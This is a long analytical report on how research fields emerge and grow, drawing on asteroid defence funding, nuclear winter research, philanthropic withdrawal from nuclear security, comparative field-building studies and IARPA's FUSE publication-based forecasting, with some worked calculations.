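The NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, says that NASA rapidly scaled up its search in response to the 2005 mandate. Given the five years of flat budgets, the mandate is unlikely to be the full explanation. More plausibly, the law gave NASA a standing justification for the search, which the agency used when asteroids became useful to its larger programmes. Events had much more influence on Congress's requests than on the funding it provided.

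### What the larger budget bought

Almost all the growth in NASA's planetary defence budget after 2014 went to the two spacecraft. The rest of the budget, which covers ground-based telescopes, orbit calculations and research, was $40.5 million in 2014 and $41.0 million in 2024. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so this funding lost about a quarter of its value.

The number of people running the programme hardly changed. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that one full-time civil servant was responsible for the work in 2014. NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but in May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. Many more people work on the problem at observatories and universities, so this is weak evidence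 of the size of the whole field. But it shows that a budget can grow more than sevenfold in ten years without a similar increase in the staff who manage it.

Discoveries of near-Earth asteroids rose 3.6-fold between 2011 and 2022, but about 90% of the increase came from objects that were probably less than 140 metres wide. Discoveries of larger ones have levelled off at about 730 a year. Grav and colleagues estimate that the existing surveys would need to find another 22,000 of these larger asteroids to meet the legal target. That would take 30 years at the current rate, and longer as the remaining ones become harder to find. Astronomers had observed almost half of known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week, so they will have to find them again to determine their orbits.

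Better equipment explains some of the jumps. The Catalina Sky Survey's *Discovery Statistics* attributes the survey's 2004–05 increase, which began before the 2005 law, to new hardware and software, and another increase from 2016 to larger cameras.

Annual discoveries of near-Earth asteroids have grown little lately. The *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) of the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre counts 3,398 discoveries in 2025, in line with the previous five years. The agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* quotes an ESA official who describes growth in the total number known as exponential, from 1,000 at the start of the century to 15,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2022. However, the growth rate implied by these figures fell from about 18% a year before 2016 to 12% between 2016 and 2022. Annual discoveries may soon rise, because the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile began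 its main survey in mid-2026.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In January 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the threshold at which NASA must notify the rest of the government. It peaked at about 3% in February and then fell almost to zero. Such scares usually end this way. Astronomers know a new asteroid's path only roughly, so its possible positions on the day of a possible impact form a long zone. If the Earth covers 1% of that zone, the chance of an impact is about 1%. New observations shrink the zone, so the chance rises while the Earth is still inside it and disappears once the Earth is outside.

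The scare was a focusing event without any damage, and it came just before a severe test of the field's support. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut NASA's science budget by 47%. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows that planetary defence funding would still have risen slightly, to $304.2 million. The mandate or the scare may have protected the field, but the same request also raised funding by 37% for Dragonfly, a mission to one of Saturn's moons, which has no legal mandate. Both increases involved projects already in development, which may be a simpler explanation. The administration also proposed cancelling a mission to study Apophis during its close approach in 2029.

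AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists, reports that congressional appropriators backed $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor in 2027 to keep its launch on schedule. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives the earliest launch date as September 2027. The telescope may need 10 to 12 years to find 90% of the objects, so NASA would reach its legal target almost two decades late. Under the 2025 budget plan, planetary defence funding would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, after the telescope's launch.

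### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter started more suddenly. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. In December 1983 five American scientists, including Toon and the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated the effect on temperature using a model of a single column of air, like the one Manabe and Wetherald had used in 1967. In many of their scenarios, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons of explosive power, a small part of the world's arsenals, could cause months of freezing if used on city centres.

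The amount of smoke in such a calculation is a product of several uncertain quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit area × fraction of fuel that becomes soot × fraction of soot that escapes rain

Suppose that fires burn 1,000 square kilometres of cities with 20 kg of fuel per square metre, 2% of the fuel becomes soot, and 80% of the soot remains after rain. That leaves 320,000 tonnes of soot in the air. If the fuel per square metre, the share that becomes soot and the share that remains are each half as large, the total falls to 40,000 tonnes, an eighth as much. The fraction of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), where the optical depth τ is proportional to the soot overhead. Halving the soot from τ = 2 to τ = 1 therefore raises that fraction from about 14% to about 37%.

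These uncertainties gave other scientists much to study, and fear of nuclear war made the subject urgent. By the mid-1980s an international project had brought together about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model to argue that the cooling would be much milder, closer to a "nuclear autumn". Research then declined, and it almost stopped when the Cold War ended. Most of the scientists had other atmospheric problems to work on, so the community could dissolve without many people losing their jobs.

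Some of the same people revived the research in 2007. Robock, Toon and their colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They assumed it would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the average global temperature would fall by more than 1°C for several years. A small team could do this because climate modellers had already built the models to study greenhouse warming. A 2019 re-run of the 1983 study also used existing climate models, including one from NASA's Goddard Institute.

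Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise so high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated a much smaller amount for the same regional war. Congress had the National Academies study the question, and the US nuclear weapons agency paid for the work. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, June 2025) identified major uncertainties at every stage from the explosions to the effects on society. It recommended that government agencies support model comparison projects like those climate modellers have run since 1990. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

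This was also a legal mandate, but Congress asked for only one report. The asteroid law set a target, so NASA's auditors can criticize the agency every few years for finding too few asteroids. No comparable target obliges anyone to keep studying nuclear winter.

### MacArthur's withdrawal

Private foundations also responded to the nuclear fears of the early 1980s. The Ploughshares Fund started in 1981, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York soon set up a programme on avoiding nuclear war. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* dates the MacArthur Foundation's work on global security to 1984. MacArthur paid for policy studies, fellowships, public education and contacts between American and Soviet experts. Little of this work was natural science, but the funding supported a community outside governments and weapons laboratories that studied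 how to prevent nuclear war.

By its own estimate, MacArthur eventually provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. If a funder with a share s of the money leaves, the others must increase their giving by

s / (1 − s)

to replace it. At 20% they need to give 25% more, but at 45% they need to give 82% more. Dependence on one funder therefore becomes disproportionately risky as its share grows, which also matters for AI safety.

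In the mid-2010s the MacArthur Foundation turned much of its nuclear work into a "big bet", a programme with a time limit and ambitious goals. The programme focused on reducing the world's reliance on the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, an evaluation found no clear route to the programme's goals for 2025 and 2030. In early 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field. It committed $30 million in final grants and ended the programme in December 2023.

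The evaluation assessed one strategy, but the withdrawal also affected grantees working on other nuclear problems. In July 2021, John Tierney, who led an arms control group in Washington, wrote to its supporters about the urgency of the situation in a letter headed *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021). The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* credited MacArthur's long commitment with sometimes helping to change the course of nuclear history. Others were less sure that new donors should fill the gap. One group of prospective donors consulted experts, a minority of whom thought that MacArthur had left for good reasons, after years of disappointing results.

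Grantees interviewed for Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* said nuclear security was the worst affected of the fields MacArthur was leaving, and pointed to its small number of donors. Their accounts are useful evidence of who was struggling, but they do not show how many organisations closed or how many specialists left. Grantees also have an interest in alarming potential donors, and those who wrote in 2021 were predicting the effects of a cut that the final grants would soften for more than two years. The field was already shrinking before MacArthur announced its exit, so that exit cannot explain all of the field's later problems.

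Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and its open nuclear threats, brought nuclear war back into the news. The MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest private funder, was still making its last grants at the time, but it closed the programme on schedule.

### One funder bound by law

Asteroid research also depends heavily on one funder, the US government. The most important difference is that NASA has a public target it has not met. Its managers neglected the target for years but could not declare the programme finished, whereas MacArthur's board could end its programme with one decision. The target seems to have kept the asteroid search going between scares and made later growth easier, although most of the money came when the work served some other purpose.

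Two cases cannot show that the mandate caused the difference. Asteroids are unusually easy to legislate about, because astronomers can count the ones they find and no group benefits from an impact. The auditors cite a survey in which six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA. Nuclear policy divides the political parties and involves rival governments, so a law that paid independent experts to criticise it might not have survived long. The two kinds of work also cost very different amounts, and government laboratories continued to study nuclear weapons whatever MacArthur did.

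Even within the asteroid field, the evidence is mixed. DART had no numerical target to meet, yet Congress funded it before NASA asked. NEO Surveyor was the most direct way to meet the legal target, but funding for it was hard to get for years. A better test would compare many small fields with and without mandates, including those whose funding stopped and whose history nobody wrote.

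## Comparisons across fields from 2005

The histories of reactor safety, climate modelling and asteroid research each suggest a different cause of growth. Since 2005 several researchers have compared larger sets of fields to look for common causes. The causes they propose range from new instruments to skilled organisers, and they disagree partly because they chose their fields differently.

### New fields as social movements

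Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new disciplines and schools of thought much as sociologists treat political movements. A movement in their sense is a group of people who act together to promote a programme of research that their colleagues find contentious. It is also political, because its success would redistribute jobs, money and attention. They offer four propositions:

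1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main ideas of their time.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, jobs, rare equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that matches the concerns of people already in the field.

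The third proposition fits the spread of Feynman diagrams well, since nearly all early users had dealt with other users in person. The fourth helps explain why NASA's asteroid budget grew when the search became useful to human spaceflight. The first is harder to apply, because Phillips and Manabe were not rebelling against meteorology, and weather services were glad to pay for better models. A research community can apparently form without being a movement in this sense, so the theory may cover only some fields.

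Frickel and Gross illustrated their argument with successes and failures, but offered the propositions as a starting point and did not test them on a systematic sample. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), Frickel said that other scholars had mostly extended the theory rather than challenged it. He wanted studies that compared disciplines and countries, because single case studies cannot show general patterns, but he had not yet worked out how to identify movements systematically over long periods. He was more confident that organisation matters. In his view, a good new idea is necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their champions build alliances and gather support.

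### Eight attempts to build a field

Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted that interview, later looked at organisers from a funder's point of view. He worked for Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to know how to help a very young field grow. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes eight cases. He chose them partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in 2016, and partly because good sources were available.

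| Case | Main source of money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | A few foundations and US agencies | Took over medical ethics from doctors |
| American geriatrics | Largely one foundation | Steady growth |
| Neoliberalism | Businesses and wealthy donors | Became a dominant economic outlook |
| Conservative legal movement | A small group of foundations, and companies | Strong influence on US courts and law schools |
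| American environmentalism | Mostly small donors | Very fast growth in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Animal advocacy | Mostly small donors | Gradual growth with many legal victories |
| Cryonics | Largely philanthropists | Remained tiny |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Largely philanthropists | Remained tiny |

Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. To build an academic field, they pay for fellowships, professorships, research centres, courses and conferences. The John A. Hartford Foundation funded nearly all of these for geriatrics, the medical care of old people, and had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Some of its programmes disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

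Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, cost far less. He puts early funding for the whole field at $10 million to $20 million. New procedures such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. From the late 1960s, foundations helped set up research centres where philosophers, theologians and others could study these questions full time. One of them, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of opening in 1971. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

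A comparison with Europe suggests that neither the scandals nor the foundations were enough to make bioethics a large field. Muehlhauser quotes Baker's point in *Before Bioethics* (2013) that new medical technology was just as disruptive there. But European medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained less important. The American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's own judgement since 1903, so courts and officials looked for experts elsewhere. This is one of the few cases where the same events reached two places and a large field formed in only one of them.

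The conservative legal movement had a different advantage, which was that its most successful academic branch, law and economics, had a lot of easy work to do. Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days. Newcomers to reactor risk found a similar supply of open problems after the criticism of WASH-1400. Law and economics also had an exceptional organiser, the law professor Henry Manne. He raised money for courses that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40% of US federal judges had attended one.

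Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, also benefited when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, because its supporters had been developing their ideas since 1938 and had an alternative ready. But Muehlhauser thinks it may have succeeded mainly because its policies favoured large companies and their owners, who could pay to promote them. Few fields that study dangers have such backers. Reactor risk assessment had this advantage to a small degree, because power companies could use it to ask for relief from regulations.

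Environmentalism is the clearest exception to the idea that organisers and their funders make fields grow. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem deserving more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Foundations gave many of the new organisations their first money, but Muehlhauser found no small group whose strategy could explain growth on this scale, and he calls the growth relatively "organic" and even accidental.

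The two failures, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, have a lot in common. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom doctors can no longer save, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. In both fields, early advocates wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the cryobiologists and chemists they most needed to recruit. Those scientists pushed back, and according to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonics supporters out.

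This is useful as a warning, but Muehlhauser admits that doubts about whether either technology can work might entirely explain the slow growth. Two cases are too few to tell whether bad manners or the technologies' poor prospects were responsible. His successful cases are also a biased sample, because he drew some of his candidates from collections of philanthropy's achievements, which are unlikely to include a conference series that led nowhere. He therefore has good evidence that ordinary methods can work, but no estimate of how often they do.

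### What came before 71 fast-growing topics

Small, Boyack and Klavans studied a larger sample in *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology* (2014). They used citations to sort 18 million papers into more than 84,000 clusters, then compared these with a second map of the same papers, made by a different method. A topic scored highly if it was new on both maps and growing quickly. They took the 25 highest-scoring topics for each year from 2007 to 2010. Some appeared more than once, leaving 71 distinct topics, and they read about each one to work out what had started it.

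Their conference slides, *Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (Small, Boyack and Klavans, 2013), give the shares:

| What started the topic | Share of the 71 topics |
|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | About 60% |
| Technological innovation | About 40% |
| Outside event, in addition to one of the above | About 56% |

Outside events played a part in 44% of the topics that began with a discovery and 75% of those that began with an innovation. Discoveries accounted for 60% of topics and innovations for 40%, so outside events played a part in 56% of all topics.

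Hardly any of the outside events were disasters. They were eleven government actions, seven software releases, seven technical standards, six clinical trials, five health threats, three product launches and one publishing event. Health threats, such as the 2009 swine flu pandemic, contributed to only 7% of the topics. The share for dangers in general is probably somewhat higher, because a government action can be a response to a danger. For instance, the slides link research on heart failure and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a safety alert from the US Food and Drug Administration.

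That example also shows how hard it is to identify a trigger. Small and colleagues date the safety alert to 2007 and the emergence of the topic to 2006, so the alert can hardly have started it. On average, topics emerged 2.3 years after the event or the most cited paper. The topic of wireless sensor networks emerged six years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding the research in 2000.

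The sample contains only topics that grew, so these shares do not show the chance that an event will start a field. The topics are also narrow. Iron-based superconductors and one gene's role in diabetes are closer in scale to Kuhn's communities of a hundred people than to climate science.

### New methods and tools

In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields and concludes that each depended on a new method or tool. About a quarter of the fields are themselves methods, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss rejects funding, large teams and luck as the common cause, and argues that how fast new fields open up depends mainly on how fast scientists create tools.

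Climate modelling fits this very well, since it began within about ten years of the first electronic computers. Reactor safety fits less well. Fault trees were essential to risk assessment, but they do not explain why it spread only after the Three Mile Island accident, 17 years after fault trees were invented.

Krauss's sample has the same weakness as the one behind the 71 topics: it includes only fields that formed. Almost all research uses some instrument or technique that an earlier generation lacked, so a historian who looks for an enabling tool behind a successful field will nearly always find one. Showing that tools determine how fast new fields emerge would also require counting the methods that opened no new field and measuring how long the others went unused.

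### Ten technologies, year by year

In a project for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment listed 29 factors that might help a field grow, to avoid picking out the most memorable cause after the fact. They then recorded whether each factor was present in each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, for ten fields that aimed to develop a technology. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, working from Wikipedia, web searches and skimmed papers.

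Snodin and Kinniment also judged when each field became self-sustaining. They looked for steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups that regularly applied for it, and broad agreement on the main problems. Quantum computing did not meet these criteria in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with general physics funding. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used encryption. Snodin and Kinniment considered the field self-sustaining by 1996, when the US government was holding workshops and inviting proposals.

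Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, a median of 18 years after the first deliberate work on the technology. Genetic circuits took the least time, at 5 years, and lab-grown meat took the most, at 63. AI, DNA nanotechnology, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries and fusion power each took between 16 and 26 years. The other two fields, atomically precise manufacturing (also called molecular nanotechnology) and a programme to reverse ageing, had not become self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years.

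The median of 18 years leaves out the two failures, so it is too optimistic as a guide to a new field. Snodin therefore also used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for cases where some patients are still alive when a study ends. At each time t_i when one or more fields succeed, the estimated share that has not yet succeeded shrinks by a factor:

S(t) = product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over all t_i up to t

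Here d_i is the number of fields that succeeded at t_i, and n_i is the number still under observation that had not succeeded before then. Just before year 26, five of the ten fields remained. Two succeeded that year, so the unsuccessful share fell from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 2/5), or 0.3.

| Years since first deliberate work | Estimated share that is self-sustaining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 16 | 30% |
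| 17 | 40% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 26 | 70% |
| 63 | 100% |

The last row depends on lab-grown meat alone. The two failed fields drop out of the calculation at 31 and 40 years, so only lab-grown meat remains by year 63, and its success takes the estimate to 100%. Without it, the estimate would reach 78% at 26 years and rise no further. The average of 31 years that Snodin reports is just as fragile. It also depends on the fields' start dates, and one reader questioned whether those for lab-grown meat and genetic circuits were comparable. Snodin replied that someone began working on lab-grown meat in the 1950s, whereas he knew of nobody who worked on genetic circuits until much later.

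### Which factors came first

Often 21 to 50 years before a field became self-sustaining, similar technologies were emerging, neighbouring fields had researchers with suitable skills, and some people were already doing theoretical work out of curiosity. In five of the eight successful fields, important advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field became self-sustaining.

Most of the other changes came in the last 20 years. The table shows which factors most often first appeared between the start of deliberate work and the point when a field became self-sustaining:

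| Fields (out of 8) | Factors |
|---|---|
| 8 | Early prototypes |
| 7 | Funding that tolerated failure; practical designs; a network of researchers in regular contact |
| 6 | Practical work; a high-profile paper; powerful people who wanted the technology; a belief that it could have a large impact |

Snodin checked whether such a pattern could arise by chance. On average, a factor first appeared in this period 44% of the time. If every factor had that same chance in every field, the probability of a given factor first appearing in this period in all eight fields would be 0.44^8, or about 0.14%. With 29 factors, the chance of this happening for at least one is about 4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result on prototypes.

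Many of the fields became self-sustaining without factors that are often considered vital: a prestigious advocate, international competition, a commercial product, wide public awareness, or an idea that was easy to sell to the public. Government support was also less essential than one might expect, although the US government funded several of the fields early on. These factors may still help, and Snodin suspects they were missing partly because they are harder to achieve.

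No single factor predicted success well, but the number of factors present did. Fields with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while those with more than 20 were quite likely to. This favours explanations that combine several causes, though the pattern may also arise because healthy fields accumulate funding, papers and prototypes.

Money was clearly not sufficient. All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a high risk of failure, but some then took more than a decade to become self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields had also received this much for ten years or more, but they lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. All eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. The agreement with Muehlhauser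 is weaker support than it seems, because both studies include molecular nanotechnology among their failures.

### How far the results apply

For each field, the same person used their judgement both to record the factors and to choose the year in which the field became self-sustaining. Anyone who sees several factors appear in 1996 will be inclined to choose 1996, which would make the factors look more predictive than they are. In a possible sign of this bias, Snodin found that the number of factors was much more closely related to success in the same year than a year earlier or later. Turning points such as Shor's algorithm may also explain this pattern, since they can change several things at once. The general relationship held when he moved the dates at random by a few years or left out three of the fields, but neither check can remove a bias that affects all ten.

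A few of the findings are also nearly true by definition. A field can hardly support itself without funding or without at least five researchers who know one another, so naturally both came first.

The study includes only two failed fields, so any difference between them and the successful ones could easily be a coincidence. It also omits fields that disappeared and left little record. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and the two they chose were well known in the futurist circles around their institute.

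None of the ten fields formed to reduce a risk. Seven of the eight successful ones promised something that companies, patients or consumers might eventually pay for, and the eighth, quantum computing, soon mattered to intelligence agencies. In a risk field, the equivalent of a prototype might be a working model of the atmosphere or a first risk assessment, but the customer for such work is usually a government or a foundation. A risk field can also still depend on one sponsor after decades, as asteroid research does on NASA. The median of 18 years should therefore not serve as a forecast for AI safety.

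### COVID-19 and the cost of changing fields

An event can draw in researchers much faster than a fellowship programme can. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 245,222 authors published on COVID-19 in 2020. Among the other five diseases they studied, the largest number of new authors in a single year was 17,968, for HIV/AIDS in 2016. By August 2021, more than 7% of all scientists who had published anything since the start of 2020 had written about COVID-19. The share was 37% among specialists in emergency and critical care medicine and 1.7% among physicists and astronomers. All 174 subfields in the study had at least one scientist who had published on the disease.

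Established scientists were especially quick to join in. Almost 19% of the most cited 2% of scientists in each subfield published on the disease, compared with 9% of all active authors with at least five papers. They may have found it easier to redirect a laboratory or get a paper accepted. The count ends in August 2021, so it doesn't show how many of these people stayed. They probably resembled a large number of existing research communities working temporarily on the same problem more than a new community.

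Many of them also had to work outside their expertise. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents were from their authors' earlier work, and found that those further away tended to have less impact. This "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades, and it also applied to researchers who moved into COVID-19 research. Impact is not the same as usefulness in an emergency, but the result suggests that when many researchers are new to a field, their number will overstate the strength of its findings.

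Changing fields early in a career may not avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes at a large American research university. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. Among those who enrolled, the average change of discipline was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time. There was no reliable sign that their later papers made up for this. The applicants who switched also had slightly weaker academic records, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. Results from one selective university may not apply elsewhere.

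Moving into a new field should be easiest where a neighbouring field already uses the same skills. Carbon nanotube researchers who moved to graphene could use many of the skills they already had, as could the atmospheric scientists who took up nuclear winter. Bioethics, by contrast, needed philosophers, theologians, lawyers and doctors to work together, and it began with centres where they could work on the new questions full time.

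### Events, methods and organisers

The most direct disagreement is between Krauss, who thinks that tools open up new fields and that funding is not the common cause, and Frickel, who thinks that organisation largely decides which ideas succeed. Part of this conflict disappears if one separates the conditions that make a field possible from those that make it grow. Organising could not have produced climate models in 1922, when Richardson had only pencil and paper. But once a method exists, Krauss's theory explains little about why one field uses it at once and another waits 20 years.

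Climate modelling and DNA nanotechnology are the best examples of growth driven by methods. In DNA nanotechnology, one chemist worked for about 20 years until the tools were good enough to attract other groups. Geriatrics and the field of law and economics are better examples of growth driven by organisers. COVID-19 research is the obvious example of growth caused by an event, but it relied on hundreds of thousands of people who were already trained. Reactor risk assessment needed both an event and a method to grow, much as Birkland's account of prepared groups would suggest. Nuclear winter research had models and intense public fear, but it almost vanished when the Cold War ended.

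The explanations also imply different uses for a funder's early money. Krauss's view implies spending it on tools. Muehlhauser's cases support fellowships and centres, and someone who thinks events drive growth would prepare proposals and keep a small group of experts together until an event happens. The two failures that Snodin and Kinniment describe slightly favour Krauss's view, since both had a decade or more of patient funding but no working prototype.

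## Forecasting growth from publication data, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began paying several teams to find out whether a field's growth can be forecast from its recent papers, without knowing why it grows. The programme, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), ran until 2017. IARPA wanted to alert analysts to emerging areas of science and technology two to five years ahead, using papers and patents in English and Chinese. Earlier government programmes, going back to one at the National Science Foundation in the 1960s, had examined a few dozen topics case by case.

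### A target borrowed from storm forecasting

The hardest part of FUSE was deciding what would count as a good forecast. Klavans and colleagues, whose team included FUSE's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, describe several attempts. Some teams ranked groups of documents and compared the ranking with expert opinion, while others ranked technical terms and checked how often researchers used them later. Very small topics were a problem because their growth rates were unreliable. Analysts also needed a score they could understand.

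After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a comparison with the weather. When meteorologists warn of a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that do arrive. The target for research forecasts was to do as well three years ahead. The measure is the Critical Success Index (CSI), which meteorologists already used:

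CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 research communities are about to grow exceptionally and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, of which 50 prove correct. That makes 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so the CSI is 50/200, or 25%. Precision, the share of warnings that came true, is 50/150, or 33%. Recall, the share of real cases that the forecaster caught, is 50/100, or 50%.

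The critical success index (CSI) leaves out correct forecasts that nothing will happen, which are easy to make when growth is rare. If the 100 growing communities are among 2,500, someone who never issues a warning is right 96% of the time but has a CSI of zero. Someone who issues 150 warnings at random will get about six right, for a CSI of 2.5%. A CSI of 25% is about ten times the score from random guessing, even though two-thirds of the warnings are wrong.

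*Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that none of the FUSE teams fully met the programme's accuracy requirements. Klavans, Murdick and Kevin Boyack reached the target in most fields three years after the programme ended.

### How the 2020 method works

Klavans and colleagues first sorted papers into communities by their citations, making two maps of science from the Scopus database. They built the first map from papers published up to 2012, then added later papers in batches until it held 38.7 million papers in 91,726 communities. They put each new paper in the community whose papers it cited most or, if it had no references, placed it by the similarity of its text. The second map, from 2019, is the one with about 105,000 communities described earlier.

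They then applied the 8% test for exceptional growth described earlier. A community passes if this growth factor is above 1.08:

(share three years after the forecast / peak share)^(1 / years between the two)

For a community at its peak when the forecast is made, this means a rise in share of about 26% in three years.

The team measured growth from a community's peak so that a recovery would not count as a boom. One community peaked in 2012 and had lost about a tenth of its share by 2014. Its share grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017, but by only 6.3% a year from 2012 to 2017, so it fell short of the 8% threshold. That threshold is a convention. Business analysts have long treated markets that grow by more than 10% a year as special, and the team subtracted the 2% or so by which publications in general were growing.

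The team then tested ten indicators and kept the four that best predicted which communities would pass:

| Indicator | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | Average of 1/(1 + age in years) for papers from the past ten years | 0.473 |
| Stage | 1/(1 + years since the peak in share) | 0.292 |
| Top journals | Papers in the 250 leading journals that year | 0.113 |
| Change in reference vitality | Whether papers cite more recent work than the community used to | 0.100 |

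Paper vitality is high when most of a community's papers are new. A community that published 10 papers two years ago, 20 last year and 40 this year scores 0.76, whereas one with steady output over the whole period scores 0.27. Before combining the indicators, the team converted each one into standard deviations above or below the average community. In 2014, for instance, research on software-defined networks had values of 5.03 for paper vitality, 3.47 for stage, 3.12 for top journals and 0.54 for reference vitality. Its score was

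0.473 × 5.03 + 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.113 × 3.12 + 0.100 × 0.54 = 3.80

This was the highest score in computing that year, and the community's share went on to grow by 45.9% a year.

Unlike the epidemic and Gumbel models, this method assumes no particular growth curve. It mostly measures momentum, the tendency of young communities at their peak to keep growing. In 2013, 18% of communities that were at their peak and had at least 20 papers went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 7% of those a year past their peak and under 1% of those three or more years past it. A community's size added almost nothing to the prediction.

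In the same figures, 967 of the 1,177 larger communities that grew exceptionally after 2013 were at their peak that year. A forecaster who simply issued a warning for all 5,397 communities at their peak would have had a CSI of 17%. With all four indicators, the method scored about 27% on forecasts from 2014. This is a real improvement, but much of the method's success comes from identifying communities that have just had their best year.

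### Information from the future

A fair test of a forecasting method on old data uses nothing from after the forecast date, which is hard to ensure with a map of science. The 2019 map placed papers from 2010 using 69 million references to earlier work and 39 million citations from papers published later. Those later citations can make a topic that went on to boom easier to recognise as a separate community. The effect may be small, since Klavans and colleagues estimate that later citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to a different community each year. They did not measure how this changed the scores.

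The team's only clean forecasts were those from 2013 and 2014 on the first map, which it had built from data up to 2012. Even these depended on the outcomes in two ways. The team derived the four weights from the same forecasts it scored, though this probably made little difference with so few weights and about 160,000 cases. More importantly, it set the number of warnings at one and a half times the number of communities that later grew exceptionally. A real forecaster has to guess that number, and a bad guess means either more false alarms or more misses.

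Eight of the ten computing communities that the clean forecasts ranked highest in 2014 grew exceptionally, including the internet of things, which grew 54.8% a year. The other two fell well short. One of them, research on the energy efficiency of mobile networks, lost 1% of its share a year.

On the second map, which did contain future information, only six of the top ten succeeded. Two of the four failures were clusters with no clear theme, which the team could label only as general computing and general image processing. A clustering algorithm can evidently group papers that no one in the field would recognise as a community, and a forecast for such a group means little.

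### Where the forecasts worked

The table shows the results for 2014 on the first map, for communities with at least 20 papers. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Field | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | CSI | CSI on second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 45.9% | 68.3% | 38% | 37% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% | 41% |
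| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42.1% | 62.2% | 34% | 29% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% | 26% | 31% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 35.7% | 50.0% | 26% | 17% |
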